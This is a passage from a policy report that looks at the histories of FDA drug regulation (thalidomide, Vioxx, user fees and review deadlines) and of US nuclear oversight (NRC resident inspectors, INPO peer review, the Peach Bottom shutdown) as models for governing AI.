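In September 1960 the American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA doctor who reviewed it, thought the evidence was poor and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the review period. She didn't know that thalidomide harmed unborn children. By the time doctors in Germany and Australia discovered this in late 1961, between 5,000 and 10,000 children overseas had been born with defects, according to *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH* (2004). The United States had only a handful of cases, but Merrell had already given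 the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on patients, and the FDA had little control over such trials.

After the 1962 law, a new drug could not be sold until the FDA approved it, however long that took. The agency also gained control over human trials, and companies had to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked. Proof that a drug works matters for safety too, because the risks of a cancer drug, for example, can be worth taking only if it is effective.

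The FDA then applied the new standard to drugs it had allowed on the market since 1938. By 1984 it had judged 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 ineffective. Companies had been selling nearly a third of these products, some for decades, though no one had shown that they worked for the uses on their labels.

### From the first dose to the decision

FDA officials described most of the modern process in testimony to the U.S. Senate (2005). It goes roughly as follows:

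1. The company tests the drug on animals and asks to try it on people. It can begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. The FDA can stop a trial at any later point by imposing a clinical hold.
2. In phase I, a small number of people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can find a tolerable dose and the most common side effects.
3. In phase II, usually several hundred patients take part. Researchers compare the drug with a placebo, another dose or another drug. The company and the FDA then meet to discuss whether to continue and how to design the next trials.
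4. Phase III trials are larger, often with thousands of patients, and supply most of the evidence on whether the benefits outweigh the risks.
5. The company submits its analysis together with the results for each patient. It also includes the full case records of patients who died or who dropped out because of side effects.
6. FDA doctors and statisticians check the analysis and often redo it. Inspectors visit some of the hospitals and clinics that ran the trials, and the factory.
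7. The FDA may consult a committee of outside experts. It then approves the drug with a label that says what the drug is for and what its dangers are, or sends the company a letter explaining why not.

The company and the FDA agree beforehand on what a trial will measure, such as survival after two years. The AI Now Institute, which studied the agency as a possible model for AI regulation, calls this both flexible and standardised. Agreeing beforehand also makes it harder for a company to wait for the results and then pick whichever measure makes the drug look best.

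The FDA has the results for each patient, so it can check what a company has left out. In 2000 a medical journal published a trial in which the painkiller Celebrex seemed to cause fewer serious ulcers than older drugs. The article covered six months. The FDA had the data for the whole trial, which lasted about a year, and by the end the advantage had largely disappeared. The agency refused to drop the ulcer warning from the label.

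Inspections can reveal that a doctor has made up data, but the officials who decide whether to approve the drug may not give that finding enough weight. In 2002 FDA inspectors visited an Alabama clinic that had recruited about 400 people for a trial of the antibiotic Ketek, more than any other site. The doctor in charge had invented patients and later went to prison. The FDA still approved Ketek in 2004, relying partly on reports from countries where it was already on sale. In 2007, after some patients suffered liver failure, the agency withdrew its approval for two of the drug's three uses.

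### What Pfizer learned about its own drug

Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. The company itself usually finds the problem that ends a project, often only because it had to prove that the drug was safe and effective.

In the early 2000s Pfizer was developing torcetrapib, a drug that substantially raised "good" cholesterol. Doctors expected this to prevent heart attacks. Pfizer tested this in a trial with about 15,000 patients and stopped the trial in December 2006, when 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, against 51 in the comparison group. The company had spent around $800 million on the drug. If Pfizer had been free to sell torcetrapib based on the cholesterol results, it would have had a strong commercial reason not to run that trial, and doctors would have struggled to notice the extra deaths among patients already at risk of heart disease.

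The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, whose work the AI Now Institute draws on, argues that by requiring proof before sale, the FDA has made medicines much better understood. Trial results also help other researchers and rival companies. No firm would voluntarily pay for all of that knowledge, since it would bear the whole cost while others shared the benefit.

Trials can still miss dangers. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000 and 5,000 people take the drug before approval, there is about a 61 per cent chance that none of them will suffer it. A drug that makes a common illness slightly more common is even harder to detect, because nobody can tell which cases the drug caused.

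### Vioxx and the naproxen theory

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. Older drugs such as ibuprofen can cause ulcers and bleeding when taken for years, and Vioxx seemed gentler on the stomach, so the agency gave it a fast six-month review. About 5,000 patients had taken it in trials. Sandra Kweder told the Senate on the FDA's behalf that these trials had shown no increase in heart attacks or strokes (*Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D.*, 2004). David Graham, an FDA drug safety scientist who testified against his own agency that day, pointed to one Merck study in which low-dose Vioxx had raised the risk of a heart attack almost sevenfold. The study was small, so that figure depended on very few cases.

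A much larger warning came in June 2000, when Merck sent the FDA the results of a trial called VIGOR. In the trial, 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis received either a high dose of Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* gives the heart attack rates as 0.5 per cent with Vioxx and 0.1 per cent with naproxen.

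Merck attributed the difference to naproxen, which it said protected the heart as aspirin does. VIGOR could not show whether this was true because it had no placebo group. Patients with untreated arthritis would have been in pain and dropped out. But to account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

Merck gave the FDA the full count of heart attacks in VIGOR, but the article that doctors read in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that November left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* describes how an article on another trial, Advantage, omitted some patients' deaths. That article's first author said that Merck had run the trial and written the first draft.

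Psaty and Kronmal (2008) used documents from lawsuits to study two trials of Vioxx in people with Alzheimer's disease or early memory loss. In April 2001, Merck's own analysis found about three times as many deaths with Vioxx as with a placebo. The report Merck sent the FDA that July used a method that left out deaths long after a patient had stopped taking the drug, and it showed a much smaller difference.

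The proof came from a trial that Merck had started to get approval for a new use, preventing growths in the colon. This trial did have a placebo group, and after 18 months the patients taking Vioxx began to have more heart attacks and strokes than those taking the placebo. Merck told the FDA on 28 September 2004 that it was withdrawing the drug, and announced this publicly two days later. According to *Baucus Hearing Statement* (2004), two million patients were taking it at the time.

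Kweder credited the FDA, which had insisted that Merck's long trials monitor heart problems. The agency deserves some of the credit, both for that and because its control over new uses gave Merck a reason to run the trial. But the answer about heart risk came more than four years after VIGOR.

### Between 28,000 and 139,000

Estimates of how many people Vioxx harmed depend on how many took it, how many of them would have had a heart attack anyway, and how much the drug multiplied the risk. Suppose 100,000 people take a drug for a year and 1,000 of them would have had a heart attack without it. The drug causes 500 extra heart attacks if it multiplies the risk by 1.5, and 2,700 if it multiplies the risk by 3.7.

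Graham found those multiples for low and high doses in a study of patients of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health insurer and hospital group. They led to an estimate of nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, which Graham called extremely conservative. The study compared Vioxx with Celebrex, so the estimate is too low if Celebrex also raises the risk, as another trial soon suggested it does at high doses.

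Graham got a higher range, 88,000 to 139,000, by using the risk multiples from Merck's own trials. Probably 30 to 40 per cent of these people died, which implies roughly 26,000 to 56,000 deaths. But one of the trials was VIGOR, so the range is too high if naproxen protects the heart a little. Patients in trials may also differ from people who take a drug in ordinary life.

*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* mentions a figure of 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. The figure comes from multiplying the 16 extra cases per 1,000 patients in the colon trial by more than 80 million users. It is almost certainly much too high, because patients in the trial could take Vioxx for up to three years, and many users must have taken it for only a few weeks.

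Even by the lowest estimate, Vioxx was a far larger disaster than the sulfanilamide poisonings, and this time the FDA had reviewed the drug before it was sold.

### Fourteen months to change a label

A committee of outside experts discussed the heart risk in February 2001, and the FDA and Merck started negotiating the label. They agreed in April 2002. KFF Health News' *FDA Asks Congress for More Authority Over Prescription Drug Warning Labels* reports that each side rejected many of the other's proposals. Kweder said that once a drug was on sale, the agency could not simply tell a company what to put on its label.

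Before approval, a company loses sales for every month it disagrees with the FDA, so it has a strong reason to give way. Once the drug is approved, the company can keep selling it while they argue. Vioxx brought in about $2.5 billion a year, or about $2.9 billion over the fourteen months of talks. The FDA could have tried to withdraw approval, but Merck could have fought that in a formal hearing, and many patients liked the drug.

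The new label described the heart attacks in VIGOR and advised against long-term use of the high dose. It put the risk under "Precautions" instead of the more prominent "Warnings". Graham said the label had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

The agency's habits made this worse. The office that had approved Vioxx would also have to act against it, and Graham thought that such offices defended their earlier decisions. The separate drug safety office could only try to persuade them. In August 2004, after Graham concluded that doctors should not prescribe the high dose, managers pressed Graham to change the conclusion. One later called the study "a scientific rumor". Kweder said that colleagues raised ordinary scientific questions and that Graham revised the conclusion voluntarily. She also pointed out that the FDA had helped to pay for the study. They also disagreed about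 how seriously the agency took the danger. Graham said that six weeks before Merck withdrew the drug, managers saw no outstanding safety concern. Kweder said that in late August the agency asked Graham for a report within two weeks because the data might affect regulatory action.

Graham also objected to the standard of proof. The FDA usually wants 95 per cent confidence that a drug works before approving it, which protects patients. Graham said that after approval the agency wanted the same confidence that the drug was dangerous, so any doubt favoured keeping it on sale. Often only a large study can provide that confidence. A trial needs about 7,700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 15 heart attacks per 1,000 patients. The FAA reversed the burden of proof in the same way when it wanted data before grounding the 737 MAX.

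The courts got more out of Merck, but slowly. The company fought each claim separately and won most of the cases that reached a verdict. In November 2007, according to Chemistry World's *The name Vioxx has become synonymous with disaster in the pharmaceutical industry*, it agreed to settle for $4.85 billion, about two years of Vioxx sales. The lawsuits also produced the internal documents that Psaty and Kronmal used.

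### What the 2007 law added

Congress gave the FDA new powers over approved drugs in 2007. The agency can order a company to study a suspected danger and can fine it for refusing. It can require special precautions, such as letting only trained doctors prescribe a drug. It can also order a change to a label. The company normally has 30 days to accept the change or object, and discussions last up to 30 more. The FDA can then issue an order within 15 days, and the company has 15 days to comply. On that timetable, Vioxx would have had its new label in about three months.

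The law also required the FDA to build a system for searching the medical and insurance records of many millions of people, so that it would depend less on doctors and companies to report problems.

It is hard to tell how much difference this has made. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* describes a study of 560 drugs approved over nearly two decades. Once the law was in place, the FDA did not take its first safety action on a drug significantly sooner than before, although it took some kinds of action earlier. The study can't show what would have happened without the law, and a company may now agree to a new label quickly because it knows the FDA could order one.

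The FDA has even less power over a medicine after approving it. On 18 July 2025, after three patients had died, the agency halted several of Sarepta Therapeutics' gene therapy trials. The same day, it asked the company to stop shipping Elevidys, an approved treatment for a muscle-wasting disease. Sarepta had to halt the trials, but it refused to stop shipments until three days later, when it gave in to public pressure.

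### Who pays the reviewers

Until 1992 taxpayers paid for all of the FDA's drug reviews. Reviews were slow, and Americans often waited months or years longer than Europeans for important medicines. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the FDA charge drug companies and hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA promised to decide on most applications by a deadline.

The FDA charged about $4.7 million for an application with clinical data in the 2026 financial year, and industry fees now pay for roughly two thirds of its work on human drugs. This is less worrying than Enron's payments to its auditor, because a drug company can't switch to another US regulator and pays the same fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug.

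The agency does need the industry's goodwill when the fees come up for renewal. Congress has to renew them every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the companies. The current law expires on 30 September 2027, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*, and in 2026 the FDA published its proposed goals for the following five years. If Congress let the fees lapse, the agency would lose the money that pays many of its reviewers.

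The FDA usually aims to decide on 90 per cent of ordinary applications within ten months and 90 per cent of priority ones within six. For most entirely new drugs, it now starts counting two months after the application arrives. No law punishes the FDA for missing deadlines, but Congress and the companies can easily count the missed ones. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

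### Approvals in the last two months

Daniel Carpenter, the FDA historian, wondered whether reviewers facing a deadline approved drugs that they would otherwise have questioned for longer. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) showed that approvals began to bunch just before the deadlines after 1992. It compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved earlier or later. The comparison covered whether companies later withdrew the drugs for safety reasons or stopped selling some versions, and whether the drugs later received the FDA's most serious warning.

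The drugs approved near a deadline did worse on all three. Their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high, though withdrawals are so rare that the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8.

After the FDA found errors in the data, Carpenter corrected them and said the conclusion still held. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected data, 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had severe safety problems. CTV News lists Vioxx among them. It also quotes the FDA's drug chief, Janet Woodcock, who replied that the agency "won't approve a drug if we are not ready".

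Difficult drugs might both take longer to review and cause more problems later, which would explain why drugs approved near the deadline did worse than those approved earlier. It does not easily explain why they also did worse than drugs approved after the deadline, which were presumably at least as difficult. But the FDA may have let a deadline pass when it saw a danger and wanted to deal with it, which would make the later approvals look unusually safe.

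*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), found the same pattern over a longer period. It suggested that reviewers near a deadline rush the last stage, when they settle the label and plans for managing risks. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, who worked for the FDA, replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the paper still had clear errors in its data and left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting for these, they found a link that was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

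With so few withdrawals, reclassifying a handful of drugs can change the result, so neither side has settled the question. The FDA also told the Senate about a study by economists that found no significant difference in safety withdrawals between drugs approved before and after the fees began. Both findings could be right, since the fees paid for more reviewers, who may have improved most decisions while the deadlines made some worse.

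### The patients who wait

Critics of the FDA argue that it is too cautious because it is usually blamed less for deaths that occur while a good drug is under review than for deaths caused by a drug it approved. A death from an approved drug may lead to a lawsuit and questions from a senator, while the family of someone who died waiting for a drug may never know that it existed. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, says that approval takes more than a year on average, after more than a decade of research, and costs over $1.1 billion. Some drugs never get that far because they would not earn enough to pay for their trials.

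In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. Others replied that the decline had started earlier, and that some of the drugs that never reached the market would probably have been useless, as many approved before 1962 were.

In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain but not in the United States, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol damaged some patients' eyes and intestines, and its maker largely withdrew it in the mid-1970s. But related drugs saved the lives of heart attack survivors, and the FDA did not approve one for that purpose until 1981. Both defenders and critics of the FDA can cite this case, because American patients avoided practolol but waited years for a better drug.

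Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, tried to measure both the benefit and the harm of the faster reviews that the fees paid for. They valued earlier access to new drugs at the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and estimated that drugs later withdrawn by their makers had caused a loss of at most 56,000 years. This supports the view that slow approval harms patients, but they calculated the gain by converting economic value into years of life, not by counting survivors. Graham's higher range for Vioxx alone implies a larger loss, since 26,000 deaths would amount to 130,000 years if each person lost only five, although a slower review might not have kept Vioxx off the market.

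The FDA has also found ways to approve drugs faster. After protests by people with AIDS, it began in 1992 to approve some drugs for serious diseases based on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, if the company promised to confirm the benefit later. This has helped many patients, but it means part of the proof comes after the drug is on sale, when the agency has the least power over the company. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, on this basis. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

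More money and staff can save time without reducing the evidence. Pfizer and BioNTech tested their Covid-19 vaccine on about 44,000 people in 2020, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use three weeks after they applied. The agency could not give every drug that much attention.

Some companies avoid part of the delay by running trials abroad. *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the United States is losing clinical trials to China, and that the health department has a plan called Operation Trialblazer to win them back. The FDA loses some control over trials when they move to China, but companies still need its permission to sell the drugs to Americans.

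### Fewer staff and unpublished refusals

In 2025 the Trump administration cut nearly a fifth of the FDA's workforce, according to Crosscheck's *Did Trump Cut Funding to the FDA?* (2026), although Congress blocked most of a proposed $400 million budget cut. The health department said the layoffs would spare reviewers and inspectors, but reviewers depend on support staff, and many other employees left voluntarily. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reports that the agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026 and that companies were finding the agency harder to deal with.

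Under the 1938 law, a shortage like this would have let more drugs onto the market. Since 1962 it has mainly delayed approvals, unless the deadlines push reviewers to approve drugs with less scrutiny. A shortage is probably more dangerous to patients when it affects the monitoring of approved drugs, because a drug stays on sale if nobody at the agency has time to look at it.

The FDA also lacks a permanent head. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned in 2026, and the Senate had not confirmed Trump's nominee, Heidi Overton, by November. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported on 1 December that some analysts expected the agency to go without a permanent commissioner for the rest of Trump's term.

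In 2025 Makary had started a programme that offered selected companies a decision in one to two months. The FDA chose drugs that it thought served national priorities, including lower prices, and some of the chosen companies had made pricing deals with the White House. Faster reviews may be good for patients, but if a regulator gives them to companies for pleasing the president, it is using its power to approve drugs for something other than safety. *FDA puts commissioner's priority voucher framework on ice* (Barrie, 2026) notes that experts consistently questioned how the agency chose the recipients. The FDA shelved the programme in November 2026.

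Makary had also made refusals more public. The FDA had long kept its rejection letters confidential, so investors and patients usually learned only what the company chose to tell them. In a 2015 study by Lurie and colleagues, FDA staff compared 61 of these letters with the companies' announcements. The companies had disclosed only 14 per cent of the agency's reasons and announced nothing about 11 of the letters. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 old letters, and that September it promised to release new ones promptly. By November 2026 it seemed to have stopped publishing them, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026).

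## Nuclear power: resident inspectors and peer review between operators

American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants. Engineers on loan from rival companies spend two weeks at a plant and help grade it, and the industry's chief executives hear the grade. The government also keeps inspectors at every plant and can order a reactor to shut down. Nuclear power is therefore a good test of whether firms can police one another, and of how much this depends on government regulation.

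Writers on AI often look to nuclear history, but not usually to its resident inspectors or peer review between operators. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and sorted them into four groups, only one of which concerns safety regulation within a country. The others deal with matters such as the invention of the bomb, arms races and treaties.

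### Promoting reactors and judging them

In 1946 Congress gave the government a virtual monopoly on nuclear technology, under the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In 1954 it allowed private companies to enter the field. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), officials mainly feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop nuclear power first, and the United States did not urgently need the electricity.

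The AEC's duty to promote the new industry soon affected how it regulated safety. Commissioner Willard Libby warned in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" could stop nuclear power before it got started. The AEC let companies start building before they had settled every safety question, as long as they gave "reasonable assurance" that the plant would not put the public at undue risk.

In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a new type of reactor, Fermi 1, at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, on Lake Erie. The AEC granted the construction permit despite reservations from its own panel of outside experts. Ten years later a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in the reactor and some of its fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

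By the early 1970s, critics who wanted stricter regulation were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. The industry, meanwhile, complained that licensing was slow, and after the 1973 oil embargo President Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing and presumably do it faster. In 1974 Congress responded to both pressures by moving regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and promotion to a different agency.

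### An office inside the plant

Nobody may run a commercial reactor without an NRC licence. According to the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, published in May 2026, a licence typically lasts 40 years, and the NRC can renew it for 20 years at a time. A company can apply for permission to build and later for permission to operate, or for both together.

The FDA loses much of its power over a company once a drug is on sale. The NRC avoids this by keeping inspectors at the plant. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, it stationed at least two resident inspectors at every site. They read logs, sit in on meetings, watch tests and walk around the plant, sometimes at night. Federal rules require the operator to give them an office and "immediate unfettered access", the same access regular employees have. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector is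 coming. The NRC normally moves inspectors to another site within seven years so that they don't become too attached to the people they inspect.

A plant with a good record gets a routine level of inspection. If inspectors find serious faults, the level rises in steps. At the worst-performing plants, the NRC expects an outside assessment of the safety culture and carries out its own. Extra inspections take up the operator's time and money, which gives it a reason to fix small problems early.

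The NRC can also demand information, revoke a licence over a false statement, and issue orders that take effect before any hearing. The maximum fine is $372,240 a day for each violation. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $50 a megawatt-hour earns about $1.2 million a day, so the maximum daily fine for one violation equals about seven hours of sales. A shutdown order costs the operator all of the reactor's sales for as long as the order lasts.

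Critics have long accused the NRC of not using these powers. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the American watchdog group POGO, complained that the NRC had closed 33 of 62 high-priority safety issues since 1984 without requiring operators to do anything. Some of those issues may have turned out to be minor, so the number alone proves little. But in 1985 one of the NRC's commissioners had accused the commission's majority of "open hostility to the regulatory mission of this agency".

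### Why rivals let each other in

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from one of the reactors. The operators misunderstood their instruments and cut the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half the core melted. Very little radiation got out, but about 144,000 people left the area.

The same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, and the operators there had also cut the emergency cooling. Their reactor was running at low power, and they found the fault in time. As with United's near miss before the TWA crash, nobody made sure that other operators learned from it.

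The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island told the industry to set and police its own standards. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) traces the industry's transformation after the accident to the risk each company posed to the others. The best-run company could lose its business because of a mistake at the worst-run one, since another accident might turn the public and the government against every plant in the country.

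The fullest public description of INPO's methods comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which considered INPO in 2011 as a model for the oil industry. At that time INPO inspected each site every two years, as follows:

1. A team of about 20 people spends two weeks studying data from the plant. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies just for this inspection.
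2. The team spends two weeks at the plant. It watches people work, and tests operators in a simulator.
3. It writes its report in about a week, and may spend another week reviewing it with INPO's president.
4. The plant replies with a plan for fixing each problem, and INPO checks on the weaker plants more often.
5. Once a year INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reads out the grade for every site.

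| Grade | Share of sites, around 2010 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 40 per cent | Congratulations at a dinner for the whole conference |
| 2 | 40 to 50 per cent | No public mention |
| 3 or 4 | 10 to 15 per cent | With a 4, the chief executive had to explain it to the others on the spot |
| 5 | None since the late 1980s | Supposed to lead to a shutdown |

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer, also charges companies less to cover damage to plants with better INPO grades. Any company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably risk losing its cover. No company had tried this by 2011. Federal rules require operators to have this kind of insurance, so INPO membership is close to compulsory in practice, even though the law doesn't require it.

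INPO had about 400 staff and a budget of $99 million in 2010, and it matched industry salaries, which few regulators can do. It was less secure in its first five years, when some members challenged it, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

INPO's reports are confidential, which encourages plant staff to be frank but prevents the public from judging the plants or INPO. INPO does tell the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC keep INPO reports secret, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticizes nuclear plant safety, has asked whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial.

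American plants have become much safer since 1979 by several measures, including the number of emergency shutdowns. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC tightened its rules in the same years, and owners found that reliable plants made more money. James Ellis, a former president of INPO, credited its success to five things: the involvement of chief executives, a focus on nothing but safety, industry support, accountability and independence. He mentioned the regulator only to say that INPO was independent of it, but INPO's best-known success suggests that it needed the regulator more than his account implies.

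### Three years of warnings at Peach Bottom

In the 1980s the Philadelphia Electric Company mismanaged Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania nuclear plant with two working reactors. INPO's president, Zack Pate, later set out the history in a letter to the company's board, and the company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC.

In December 1984 INPO's team found performance declining and told the company's two top executives. INPO returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5, the lowest grade. TMI-Alert, a local watchdog group, says the team listed 431 shortcomings. Pate called the standards "unacceptably low". The executives were so defensive at the next meeting that INPO sent them a special letter about it, and in April 1986 Pate went to Philadelphia to see them privately. By October the grade had improved to a 4.

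The company responded with improvement programmes in 1985 and 1986, and thought it saw progress. But its executives believed the trouble was confined to Peach Bottom, because their newer plant, Limerick, was doing well. Pate thought the trouble came from head office, and that Limerick did well because the company had sent some of its best people there. INPO could embarrass the executives and affect the company's insurance premiums, but it could not make them accept his view. Peach Bottom kept running for 15 months after getting the lowest grade.

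INPO's lack of legal power was only part of the problem, because the NRC's warnings failed too. In 1985 an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls, according to TMI-Alert, but the agency did not charge the company with a violation. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 and complained of a "generally complacent attitude" among the operators. That November the NRC's chairman met the company's chief executive privately. The NRC could have closed the plant at any time, but the company apparently did not expect it to.

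Late in 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to sit with the operators and make them more professional. The engineers told managers what they saw, and when nothing changed they told the NRC, which received their report on 24 March 1987. A week later the NRC ordered the one reactor that was running to shut down within 36 hours.

According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), control room staff had been sleeping or not paying attention for at least five months, particularly on the night shift, and managers knew or should have known. The Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reported that on one occasion a shift superintendent and three of the four reactor operators were dozing at the same time.

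The National Commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown. Pate's own letter gives the credit to the six engineers. INPO had noticed poor discipline and weak supervision, but neither its visiting teams nor the NRC's resident inspectors had discovered that whole shifts were asleep. (The company alleged that an operator had twice had to wake an NRC inspector in the control room, and the NRC investigated.)

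People who work beside the operators every night see more than inspectors do, so a regulator needs them to speak up. Peach Bottom's own employees had reason to stay quiet. Two weeks before the shutdown, the NRC had fined the company $50,000 for illegally dismissing a worker who had been exposed to radioactive gas. The General Electric engineers probably found it easier to talk because they worked for a different company.

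### How INPO reached the board

After the shutdown the chief executive asked INPO for help, and INPO set up a panel of five people from the industry. The company sent the NRC a recovery plan in August 1987 without properly consulting the panel. Pate told a committee of the company's board that the plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that the improvements would not last because head office had not changed. In September INPO gave the plant another rating of 5. When its team presented more findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were raising all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

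In December INPO asked to see the company's internal investigation. The company refused, then gave in when Pate insisted. INPO's manager found a seven-inch stack of interview records that nobody had analysed. In the interviews, staff had described video games, rubber band fights and a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

Pate wrote to the board on 11 January 1988. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at head office had. He asked the company to send copies of the letter to the insurer, which could charge more, the plant's co-owners, who could sue (and did, that July), and the NRC, which could keep the plant closed.

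Austin forwarded the letter on 29 January, saying it raised "no new substantive issues". He was largely right, since INPO had been telling the executives much the same thing for three years. He resigned five days later, and the chairman retired in April.

The shutdown had made it expensive to ignore those old criticisms. TMI-Alert's chronology shows that the company was spending an extra $5 million a month to buy electricity elsewhere, and that the state made it cut its prices by $37 million a year until the plant reopened. By August 1988 it had lost more than $90 million. The NRC's fine that month was a record $1.25 million, but this was only about a seventieth of that loss. The NRC voted to let the plant reopen in April 1989, more than two years after closing it, and warned that it would be watching closely (Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*).

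A shutdown order can force a company to change, but it doesn't identify the changes needed. INPO had also helped the board to identify them, in a way that the NRC could not easily have done. Pate had run INPO for years, his teams had visited the plant repeatedly, and he could tell directors that the rest of the industry thought their executives were the problem. The NRC had reached a similar view by September 1987, when it rejected the company's claim that the fault lay mainly with the plant.

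Outsiders still had trouble finding out what INPO knew. In September 1988 Pennsylvania's governor had to order the company and INPO to hand over their files on Peach Bottom, and the company appealed.

The NRC did not learn every lesson from Peach Bottom either. In 2007 a former security manager told it that guards at the plant were sleeping on duty. The agency passed the complaint to the plant's owner, by then called Exelon, which found nothing wrong. A guard then filmed his colleagues asleep, and the video reached a television station. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* contrasts the 1987 shutdown with the NRC's mild response this time, which involved no fine. A milder penalty was reasonable, because a sleeping guard is less dangerous than a sleeping reactor operator, but the NRC's decision to ask the company to investigate itself is harder to defend.

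### Paying for a competitor's accident

Nuclear operators also have to pay for one another's accidents. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only part of the risk. With the current figures, the scheme works like this:

1. The operator buys $500 million of liability insurance for each site.
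2. If an accident does more damage than that, the operators of all the large reactors in the country share the rest equally. They owe up to about $158 million per reactor, and pay no more than about $25 million of it in any year.
3. With about 95 reactors, this raises up to $15 billion. A surcharge of up to 5 per cent for legal costs brings the total, including the insurance, to about $16.3 billion.
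4. The operators owe nothing beyond that. Congress has promised to consider what else to do for the victims.

Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage. Insurance pays the first $500 million, which leaves $9.5 billion, or $100 million for each reactor. A company with ten reactors would owe $1 billion for an accident at a plant it had never owned or run.

Jack Devanney, an engineer and a fierce critic of the NRC, calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks it explains why the industry founded INPO. The dates only partly support his explanation. Congress introduced the shared payments in 1975, but the industry created nothing like INPO until after Three Mile Island. In 1979 each reactor owed at most $5 million for someone else's accident, which was not much of a threat to a utility. Congress raised the maximum to $63 million in 1988.

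Fear of closure is probably still a stronger motive than the shared payments. Closing a 1,000-megawatt reactor for a year would cost its owner about $400 million in sales at $50 a megawatt-hour, two and a half times the most it could owe for a competitor's accident. But the payments also give companies a financial reason to care about one another's safety, and companies would owe them even if the government let every other plant keep running.

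Critics are right to call the limit on liability a subsidy, since operators don't pay to insure against damage above $16.3 billion. But the subsidy could be small. Its value depends on how likely a very large accident is, which nobody knows well. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million a year for each reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked their method in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at only about $600,000.

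Removing the limit on liability might not make operators much more careful, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Japanese law put no limit on what the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) would owe for an accident, but required it to have only 120 billion yen of cover, about $1.5 billion at the time. TEPCO could not pay for the 2011 accident at its Fukushima Daiichi plant, so the Japanese government had to rescue the company and took control of it. By 2023 officials expected compensation alone to reach 9.2 trillion yen, roughly $60 billion.

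### A hole in the lid

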